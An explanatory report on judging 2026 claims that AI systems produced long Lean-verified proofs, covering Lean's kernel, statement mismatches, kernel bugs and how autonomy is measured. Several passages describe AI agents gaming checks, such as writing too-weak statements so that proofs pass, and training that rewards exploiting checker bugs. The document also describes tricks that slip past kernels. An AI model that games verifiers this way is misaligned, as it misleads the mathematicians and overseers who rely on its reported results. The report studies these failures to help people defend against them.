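# Judging claims that AI completed long mathematical projects on its own, and what they say about capability trends

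## What a computer-checked proof is and what a lab reports about one

A computer-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a language so exact that a program can confirm every step. Writing definitions, statements and proofs in such a language is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it. For decades it was slow work for a few specialists. In 2026 AI companies began to announce very long computer-checked proofs. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, ran to 17 million lines. A day after its release, volunteers certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

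The computer checks only that the proof is valid. When people cite announcements like these as evidence of how fast AI is improving, they depend on the company's own account of how long the work took, how much people guided it and how much effort it would have taken human experts.

### One small theorem in Lean

Most of these projects use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Here is a Lean version of the fact that two odd numbers add up to an even one:

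```
theorem odd_add_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

After the theorem's name come two integers, m and n, and two hypotheses: `hm` is the assumption that m is odd, `hn` the same assumption about n. The conclusion follows the colon. Everything before `:=` is the statement and everything after it is the proof, which here is only the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file but issues a warning, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, explain. A real proof puts three lines in its place:

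```
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line uses the assumption that m is odd to get an integer a with m = 2a + 1, and the second does the same for n and b. The last line gives a + b + 1 as the number whose double is m + n, and uses `omega`, a built-in procedure for integer equations, to prove that 2a + 1 + 2b + 1 = 2(a + b + 1). Lean users call such commands tactics. De Moura (2025), in *Verified Collaboration*, compares them to moves in a game whose board shows what remains to be proved.

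A bug in a tactic, or a mistake by the person or model choosing tactics, matters little because tactics only assemble a formal proof, which a separate small program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects. Everything in Lean has a type. The number 1, for example, has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof is an object of that type. The proof above amounts to a function that takes two integers, with evidence that both are odd, and returns evidence that their sum is even. The kernel checks that the function has the right type, much as an ordinary compiler checks that a function meant to return a number does so. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give the kernel's length as a couple of thousand lines. Since even a short program can contain mistakes, Lean's developers recommend also running proofs through independently written checkers. Breitner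 (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 such checkers.

Underneath every proof lie axioms, which the kernel takes on trust. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` yields an element of any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once someone has grouped them into classes, as a clock face does with 1 and 13.

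Users can add their own axioms, including false ones. The Lean manual page *Axioms* assumes a falsehood and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. The placeholder `sorry` also relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used only in its lemmas, so a `sorry` in any of them shows up as `sorryAx`.

The small theorem takes its definitions of "odd" and "even" from Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users write and review together. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* reports that Mathlib had 283,067 theorems, 134,678 definitions and 772 contributors in July 2026. This fact about odd numbers is one of those theorems, so a proof that cites it needs one line instead of three. A project of any size can likewise use whatever Mathlib contains, but has to build the rest. The Lean community's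 *Did you prove it?* explains that Mathlib also contains statements of famous theorems and conjectures, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, which its maintainers have compared with the originals.

Human teams plan a computer-checked proof with a blueprint, which splits the proof into small statements and shows which depend on which. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* gives the example of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less common among larger numbers. Volunteers with a few free hours at weekends worked through the statements in its blueprint one at a time, until participants in a June 2025 workshop finished the rest in five full days.

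### Formalizing a proof and finding one

A team that formalizes a known proof knows that the theorem is true and roughly how the argument goes. The job is hard because the published version leaves so much out. Authors skip steps that experts find obvious, and they cite decades of other papers, few of which anyone has formalized. Finding a formal proof of each step means searching through a vast number of possible moves, though the kernel can test each candidate with little computation. The kernel can't test whether the statements and definitions say what a mathematician meant, so a person has to read them and judge. Formalizers sometimes change the mathematics too. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) describes how the team working on a theorem about sphere packing avoided some technical results by finding a more direct argument for that part.

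Finding a new proof is a different task, since nobody knows how to prove the statement or even whether it is true. If the proof is in ordinary language, people must also check it. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 with prose proofs that human graders marked. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved five of the same six problems in Lean, whose kernel checked the proofs. Research proofs take longer to check. Quanta Magazine describes a proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, first posted in a form that experts found slow to work through. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago redid the computations and wrote a clearer exposition, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI separately proved a version of the statement formally.

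Producing a new proof together with its formal version is harder still, because the system must find the argument and also build, in Lean, everything the argument rests on. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, is an example. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it was released as Lean code with no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Finding and formalizing a proof together has advantages. Anthropic reports that Claude tries out ideas on partial formal proofs, much as it would run a numerical simulation. Researchers have also started to wait for the check. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result that Lean had not yet verified.

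The written and formal versions of a proof can also differ. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but the check does not show whether the written argument is correct.

The table sorts the main announcements by whether the result was already known, which matters for judging ability. Three of its entries are based on press and secondary accounts: The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

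| Date | Theorem or result | Lab | Known or new | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Five of six Olympiad problems | ByteDance | Known (contest problems) | *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* |
| March 2026 | A 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics | Meta | Known | Gloeckle and colleagues (next section below) |
| May 2026 | Nine open problems of Paul Erdős | Google DeepMind | New | The Brief |
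| August 2026 | Ten problems open for at least a decade | OpenAI | New | noze |
| August 2026 (dates of the run) | Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | Known | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | New | Scientific American |
| October 2026 | 377 results | OpenAI | New | Torres |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic (Alpöge) | New | Lean and Mathlib communities |

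### How a team of agents builds a proof

An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses tools such as a file editor or Lean, reads the output and chooses its next step. One agent is enough for a small theorem. It writes a proof, Lean returns an error or a list of goals still open, and the agent revises until Lean's kernel accepts the proof. This does not work for longer projects. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) first tried a single supervising agent that launched a helper for each theorem. This setup could not get beyond simple papers or book chapters because the supervisor could keep track of only part of the project at once.

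Labs therefore run the model inside a harness, which is software that assigns work, stores progress and connects the agents to their tools. Many harnesses are organized around a graph of statements. Chen, Lu and colleagues, who built the platform behind the Fermat proof, give an example in *Prove2Me* (2026). It uses a theorem of Hao Huang about the n-dimensional cube, which says that if someone marks more than half of the cube's corners, some marked corner has at least √n marked neighbours. An agent first proves this while assuming several smaller statements, including a classical theorem about the eigenvalues of matrices. Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the smaller statements. Each of these becomes a node of the graph that any agent can work on, and agents can split a hard node again. The system in *Turing Agent* (2026) also accepts a split only after Lean has verified that the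 parts imply the whole. No node may depend on itself, even indirectly, which rules out circular arguments.

Agents can work on independent nodes at the same time if their edits don't conflict. When they all edit the same files, their edits interfere, and a change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile whatever depends on it. Prove2Me avoids this by storing each statement separately from its proofs and never altering it after publication. An agent can submit a disproof if a statement appears false. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), each worker receives one node with its formal statement frozen, so the worker cannot make its task easier by changing the theorem. It must either prove the statement or report why it should not be proved yet.

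Much of the work fails along the way. Gloeckle and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used about 30,000 agents on their textbook and list some 3,300 as successful. Some agents wrote statements, others proved them, and reviewer agents sent faulty work back. Finished pieces waited in a single queue, and some no longer fitted the rest of the code by the time they reached the front. The researchers relaunched the system several times because of performance problems. After a week it had proved all 340 of its target theorems and definitions. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that early attempts at the Fermat project, made without the platform, failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work.

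### The separate claims in an announcement

A typical announcement makes seven claims that each need their own evidence: what theorem was proved, how the proof was checked, how long the project took, how autonomously the AI worked, how large the project was, how much it cost, and how it compares with human effort.

Readers can misunderstand what was proved even when the lab states the theorem correctly. In August 2026 Anthropic published a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had to explain that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. The computer check consists of several tests that finish at different times. On the evening of 20 November, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled and that two independent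 checkers had accepted the whole proof, while two other tests were still running.

A project's reported duration depends on when the lab starts counting, and a lab may count only the run that worked. Autonomy, the degree to which a run proceeded without human decisions, corrections or ideas, varies just as much. News coverage presents both OpenAI's 377 October results and the Riemann proof as mathematics by AI. Torres cites a contrast that Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes drew between the October results, most of which came from a single prompt, and the Riemann proof, which took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

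Reports measure the size of a proof and the resources used to produce it in different units, which are easy to mix up. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* puts the Fermat proof at 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Anthropic says the work used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text a model writes. Gloeckle and colleagues instead give a cost in dollars for their own project, roughly $100,000, and compare it with their estimate of experts' salaries. Comparisons with human effort often use calendar time, which doesn't measure how many hours anyone worked. Chen and colleagues report that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a formalization requested by the mathematician Peter Scholze, took about eighteen months of community effort. Lee says the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture on stacking spheres took ten years.

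A headline about a computer-checked proof can be true and still mislead. Suppose every part of this invented one is true: "AI proves Harrow's theorem on its own in nine days, with four million lines of computer-checked proof, for $90,000. Experts would have needed ten years." Harrow proved the theorem in 1987, and the system followed Harrow's paper. The nine days were the last of five attempts, spread over two months. Nobody intervened during those nine days, but two mathematicians had spent the spring dividing the paper into 600 lemmas. A script generated a million of the lines. The $90,000 paid for the final attempt only, and the ten-year figure came from a group of weekend volunteers who also meant to leave a library that others could use. The flawless Lean check confirms the proof, but not how much of the work the AI did, how long it took or what it cost.

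A computer-checked proof can also mislead when the company reports its work honestly. Suppose the same company gave its system one prompt and nothing but Mathlib, left it alone for nine days, and reported every attempt and the full cost. If the formal statement contains an extra assumption that Harrow never made, the kernel will accept the proof, but the system will have proved an easier theorem than Harrow's.

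## What "checked in Lean" does and does not establish

An extra assumption, as in the Harrow example, is one of several faults that a successful check can leave in place. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known users, proposed four questions for anyone who reads that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it, especially if an AI system wrote the code. They come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog:

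1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean processes every file without an error?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A computer can determine whether the code compiles and what it proves, and can make a hidden kernel bug very unlikely. A reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics has to judge whether the statement is the right one.

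### Does the statement match?

Buzzard's example, given here with different names, is a plausible attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def FermatAttempt : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements. This one says that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles the definition anyway, because a `Prop` can be false. Adding the assumption that x, y and z are not zero fixes the statement.

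This mistake does little damage, since nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. Suppose someone wants to formalize "every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes" and expresses "sufficiently large" by assuming that n is larger than every k:

```
theorem large_even (n : ℕ) (heven : Even n)
    (hlarge : ∀ k : ℕ, k < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n :=
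  absurd (hlarge n) (lt_irrefl n)
```

The theorem assumes a natural number larger than all natural numbers, which cannot exist because it would have to be larger than itself. The one-line proof derives this contradiction, from which anything follows. The same line would prove that 2 + 2 = 5 under the same hypothesis. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous, meaning that it is true but applies to no number. The proof contains no `sorry` and adds no axioms, and every kernel will accept it. In a correct version, the claim would be that there is some number N such that every even n above N is the sum of two primes. To test for vacuity, one can look for a single example that satisfies all the hypotheses, or have a model try to derive a contradiction from them.

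Real mistakes are usually harder to spot. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes the formalization of a probability textbook with AI agents and lists what can go wrong. An agent may prove only a special case, add a hypothesis that contains the difficult part of the argument, or move that part into a helper lemma that assumes what it should prove. Lean also requires every function to return a value for every input, so the average of a random variable gets a fallback value even if the average doesn't exist. An early definition of variance in the project compiled even though it omitted the assumption that the quantities involved exist. The project therefore has a reviewer compare each formal statement with the textbook after the build succeeds, and again if either changes.

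A mathematician who reads Lean can often quickly check that a short formal statement matches the intended theorem. This is easiest for famous problems such as Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement Mathlib's maintainers have already reviewed. Timothy Chow made this point in a discussion among Lean users that Rute (2025) opened with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*. Chow considered it much harder for an average referee to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an unfamiliar theorem in a preprint, even when the author cooperates. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that the risk of a mismatch grows when an AI system writes the formal statement as well as the proof.

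Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that no program can do the comparison in full generality. They show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can solve. Their theorem rules out a program that translates every possible text correctly, but it doesn't rule out a person or a model translating a particular statement correctly.

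### When the definitions are missing from Mathlib

A reader who checks a statement must also check every definition it uses. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem requires only whole numbers and powers, but stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, requires objects that Mathlib does not yet define. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version of the conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state it.

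The same difficulty affects one of the largest proofs of 2026. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine into a third and each can be undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which cannot be broken down further, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Each belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. On the project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state that Lean's kernel checked every logical step (*The Classification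 of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). They also found an issue in a published argument for one of the results the proof relies on and had to use a different one.

The file that states the theorem is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code, and imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. According to Buzzard's Xena post, about 5,600 of those lines matter for the meaning of the theorem, because they define terms such as the individual sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Reading them is a far smaller job than reading the proof, which is about 7,700 times as long. But Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

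### Is a proof evidence that the statement is right?

Buzzard adds that by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. If the lines meant to define one sporadic group defined something else, the real group, which is finite and simple, would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and could not be proved unless Lean had a bug. A finished proof therefore rules out mistakes that would make the statement false, like the zero in Buzzard's version of Fermat.

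A Lean check doesn't exclude mistakes that make the statement weaker. If the definition of one infinite family wrongly included extra groups, every finite simple group would still be on the list, so the theorem would remain true but be easier to prove. The same would happen if the definition of "simple" were too strict, since there would be fewer groups to account for. The length of Axiom's proof gives some reassurance, because a very loose definition would probably have allowed a much shorter one. But agents following a plan from the literature might not notice a shortcut.

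Both kinds of mistake occurred when Feng, Pu and colleagues had AI agents formalize a logic textbook (*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, 2026). The textbook states a condition on one rule of inference at the very end of a long definition, and the agents left it out. Lean accepted the result. The mistake surfaced only when agents kept failing to prove a later theorem, and even then they couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Elsewhere the agents wrote statements that were too weak, which made later lemmas trivial to prove, so the successful proofs hid the problem. Human experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of its major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but a successful proof will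 always be poor evidence that a statement is strong enough.

Proving known facts about a definition is a better test. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves for each how many elements it has and that it is simple. If someone proved that Tau Ceti's versions are the same groups as Höhn's, a mistake could survive only if both projects had made it. The other 11 sporadic groups and some of the infinite families would still need other checks.

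### OpenAI's October release

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Buzzard's Xena post, the main source on their Lean code, says that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted these figures, believes that the code for OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis also doesn't state the main theorem.

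OpenAI published the Lean code alongside the papers but never claimed that it covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished on the release date. A reader who sees a Lean file attached to a paper can easily assume that it covers all of the paper's main theorems.

Forty-five percent of 722 is about 325 papers, but Buzzard later speaks of "the 290 OpenAI theorems which come with Lean code" and includes in them the 38 that leave out the main theorem. Perhaps one figure counts papers and the other theorems. The 290 could also be what is left after removing the 38, since the two add up to 328, which is 45% of 722, but that doesn't fit Buzzard's wording. The choice of reading makes little difference. About one in eight of the Lean files leaves out the main theorem, and between 35% and 40% of all the papers have Lean code that at least states it. Torres's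 figure of 377 for the same release counts results, not papers, so it can't be used as the total for these percentages.

Three papers in OpenAI's release have also been retracted, all because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. A kernel would not have accepted a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so a Lean check can catch errors of this kind. Three retractions are too few to estimate how much less reliable the roughly 400 other papers without Lean code are. Buzzard stresses that nobody has systematically applied the four questions to the papers with Lean code, but sees no reason to expect that those papers would fail.

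### Does the code compile?

Lean code that compiled for its author may fail for others, because Lean has a new release every month and old code often stops working. Authors therefore need to publish a complete project, which records the versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses. The Lean community guidelines also require the file with the main theorem to be part of the build. If no other file imports that file, the build may succeed without checking the theorem.

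Anyone with a laptop can run this test on a small project, but the largest projects need much better hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because AI-written code could in principle delete the files of whoever compiles it. Projects keep growing, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) mentions one of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion.

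Mathematicians no longer need to be Lean specialists to get a Lean version of their own work to compile. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify a paper. The model can write the code and repair it until it compiles. The mathematician knows exactly what the theorem should be, but has to learn enough Lean to check whether the code expresses that theorem.

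### Does the code prove that statement?

A project can compile without proving its main theorem. Lean's editor puts a blue double tick next to a theorem even if one of its lemmas contains a `sorry`. This has misled at least one AI company. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recalls that some proofs published with the model DeepSeek-Prover V2 in 2025 were false. In an old version of Lean, a command that searches for a suitable lemma could fail and fill the gap with `sorry` without warning. Running `#print axioms` would have exposed the gap.

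An axiom listing is not enough if the code interferes with the checking. Lean lets users write metaprograms, such as tactics, which run while Lean builds a project and create definitions and proofs. A malicious metaprogram can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used one to "prove" a false statement, and the axiom listing didn't reveal the trick. A tool called lean4checker catches many such tricks by reading the finished proofs from disk and running them through the kernel again.

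In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny built six small Lean files to show which checks catch which problems. All six compile. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in the sixth, 1 counts as a prime number. Axiom listings and strict rules about axioms expose two of the files. A third bypasses the kernel, and only a fresh run through the kernel exposes it. The other three rely on misleading definitions and pass every automatic check, including a second kernel, so someone has to read them to find the problem.

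Lean's developers recommend a stricter test for proofs from authors one can't trust, and in the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* they put AI-generated code that nobody has reviewed in this category. The test uses a tool called comparator and two files. The challenge file contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and comes from someone the checker trusts. The solution file contains the same theorem with a proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes the procedure:

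1. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results in a plain format.
2. It confirms that the theorem is identical in both files, including every definition that the statement uses. An author who has quietly changed the meaning of "+" fails here.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through the kernel, and through further kernels if the user asks for them.

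Anyone with some experience of Lean can run comparator, but the result depends on the challenge file. If that file contains the impossible hypothesis from the example above, comparator will still confirm that the proof matches the file. A challenge that leaves a definition for the solver to fill in is also easy to game. Suppose the solver must supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". The solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, prove that it is equivalent to itself, and pass. Lean's developers therefore want someone to review every solution to such a challenge.

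An AI system can benefit from a bug in Lean without any plan to deceive, as the DeepSeek case shows. If its training rewards proofs that Lean accepts, it will also learn from those that Lean accepts by mistake. Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without someone asking it to.

### Does the code exploit a bug?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve even numbers, and triple odd ones and add 1, every starting number eventually leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no `sorry` and passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language.

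de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Users of Lean can define new types, and the kernel has to check each definition. For one complicated kind of definition, it failed to check one part. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, and therefore anything at all. Ordinary Lean code can't do this, because another part of Lean rejects the definition before the kernel sees it. Only a metaprogram that passes the definition straight to the kernel can exploit the bug. Three days after Kumar's release Kiran Gopinathan isolated the fault, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

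Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had a different bug, and the disproof exploited both. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so a current copy would have rejected the disproof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the Lean fix, warns that the exploit also worked under comparator and urges users to update nanoda.

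Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura's postmortem described something close to one. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel and had found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Paulson's historical point stands, because these mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than an announced theorem, but they do show that two separately written kernels seldom share a mistake. A third kernel, lean4lean, did share the Collatz bug, because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. A second kernel therefore helps most if different people wrote it from scratch.

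Security researchers at Trail of Bits found a different sort of problem, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean's kernel can work out a calculation step by step from the definitions, or Lean can compile the calculation into fast machine code and accept the answer without checking it. The two methods disagreed on one obscure operation, extracting one character at an extremely distant position in a short text. The definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The researchers used this disagreement to derive a contradiction, then used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines that received blue ticks. The kernel had no bug. Lean records its reliance on compiled code as an additional axiom, which `#print axioms` listed next to the standard three.

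The recommended checks therefore catch most such cases. The axiom listing shows whether a proof relies on the compiler, comparator detects an altered statement or an unauthorized axiom, and a mistake in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another. The known kernel bugs also take deliberate effort to exploit, so an agent that writes ordinary proofs won't run into them by accident. The Collatz case shows that someone with a capable model can make that effort, and that when a proof is checked with two kernels, both have to be up to date.

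Lean's developers have since made the test easier to run and harder to pass with an invalid proof. De Moura reports that since October a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, checks a project with the official kernel and four others. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, so the assurance it provides is not completely independent of that kernel. The proof also can't rule out a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner made a second version in another programming language.

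All of this assumes that Lean's logic is free of contradictions. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a close relative of this logic into standard set theory with some additional assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in that related logic would therefore imply a contradiction in set theory with those assumptions.

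### Four questions for one website

*The Footprint Moved* reports what happened when Artificial Wasteland, a site whose pages AI models write, applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. An update to Lean had also changed how it fills in a routine step, so eight theorems now used a standard axiom that the pages said they avoided, even though nobody had changed the proofs. All the kernels accepted the repaired files. This was a small self-assessment in which AI agents did the reading, but most of the faults were in what the pages said, and the kernels found none of them.

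### A scale of verification

Many announcements use "checked in Lean" for very different amounts of checking. The scale below orders these amounts by what people outside the lab have confirmed.

| Level | What has happened | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lab says that Lean accepts its proof | Everything, since nobody else can look |
| 1 | The lab has published the complete code | The code may not compile |
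| 2 | Outsiders have compiled it | A lemma may contain `sorry` or rest on a false axiom |
| 3 | Outsiders have listed the main theorem's axioms and found only the standard three | A metaprogram may have bypassed the kernel or changed what the statement means |
| 4 | Outsiders have run comparator with a challenge file they trust | The proof may exploit a bug in the official kernel |
| 5 | Outsiders have rechecked the proof with an up-to-date second kernel | Both kernels, the sandbox or Lean's logic may be faulty, which is very unlikely |

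The levels measure confidence in the proof, and a proof can reach level 5 even if the statement it proves is vacuous. Confidence in the statement therefore needs a separate entry that records who has compared it with the original theorem and whether they also read the definitions.

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis does well on both counts, since independent kernels accepted it and Mathlib's maintainers had reviewed the statement long before. Axiom's classification has public code, and Axiom reports that the kernel accepts every step, but Buzzard knew of nobody who had checked all the definitions. OpenAI's October papers without Lean code are not on the scale. The rest start at level 1, and about 38 of them would still have an unchecked main theorem at level 5.

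## How much people did while the system worked

Checking a proof doesn't show whether its ideas came from a person or a model, and labs often describe who did the work in a single phrase. Anthropic reports that Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem "working largely autonomously" for 11 days. In *Transformation*, Quanta's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, Kakaes credits the Navier–Stokes proof to 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both may be accurate, but a reader can't tell from them what the people did.

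### Six questions behind one word

"Autonomous" can refer to the answer to any of these questions:

1. Who chose the problem? People usually do, although a system may end up solving a different one. Anthropic had asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis when it found the related result that the company published in August 2026.
2. Who supplied the ideas? A person may suggest the overall strategy, a single trick or nothing.
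3. Who set priorities? Someone has to decide which lemma to work on next and when to give up on an approach.
4. Who corrected errors? Lean rejects invalid steps, but a person may notice that a definition is wrong or that a plan can't work.
5. Who restarted or re-engineered a failed run? Meta's researchers, for example, relaunched their textbook system several times.
6. Who decided that the work was finished? The kernel can confirm a proof, but a person often judges whether it answers the question.

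A lab could truthfully write "largely autonomously" about a run in which the model had every idea and engineers restarted it twice a day, or about one in which a mathematician wrote out the whole strategy and then left the agents alone.

The number of hours without intervention is just as easy to misread. Suppose two runs last ten days each. In the first, a mathematician pastes in a 30-page strategy, and the system then works for 240 hours without intervention. In the second, the system is given only the statement of the theorem, but the server keeps crashing and an engineer types "continue" 60 times, about once every four hours. By this measure, the first run looks about 60 times as autonomous, even though a person supplied its strategy and the model came up with every idea in the second.

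The first run would even qualify for the top level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents. At that level, the researcher brings an idea, or at least a well-posed question, and outlines a plan with goals, constraints, failed approaches and promising directions. The agent then works for hours or days while the researcher occasionally reviews its progress. This definition is useful advice on how to divide the work, but it is a weak measure of what the model contributed because the person may have had the main idea.

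Counting prompts doesn't help much either, since a single prompt can contain a bare question or somebody's best idea. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI completed the work with one prompt, sent after rumours of their method had reached the company. Scientific American quotes the allegation and reports OpenAI's denial. The two sides disagree about what OpenAI knew when it wrote the prompt, and the number of prompts can't settle that.

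### DeepMind's grades

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, proposed that every AI-assisted result should get two grades, one for autonomy and one for mathematical significance. The team works at Google DeepMind and modelled the idea on the standard levels for self-driving cars. It has three grades for autonomy:

| Grade | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
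| H | Primarily human | People produced the core mathematics, and the AI did minor work such as literature searches or routine proofs |
| C | Collaboration | People and the AI both contributed something essential |
| A | Essentially autonomous | The AI produced the core mathematics without any essential human intervention |

Significance is rated from 0 to 4. Level 0 results would suit a contest or a student exercise, and level 1 results are new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 covers nearly everything that professional mathematicians publish. Level 3 is for results that belong in the five leading general journals, and level 4 is for landmarks of a generation, such as the original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In February 2026 the team rated none of its own results above level 2.

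Its best example of an A2 is a paper on eigenweights, certain constants in arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had calculated some of them but didn't know a general formula. They gave the problem to Aletheia, a DeepMind agent that drafts a proof in ordinary language, then checks and revises it until the proof passes its own verifier or the agent runs out of attempts. Aletheia found the formula using techniques from another field that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians.

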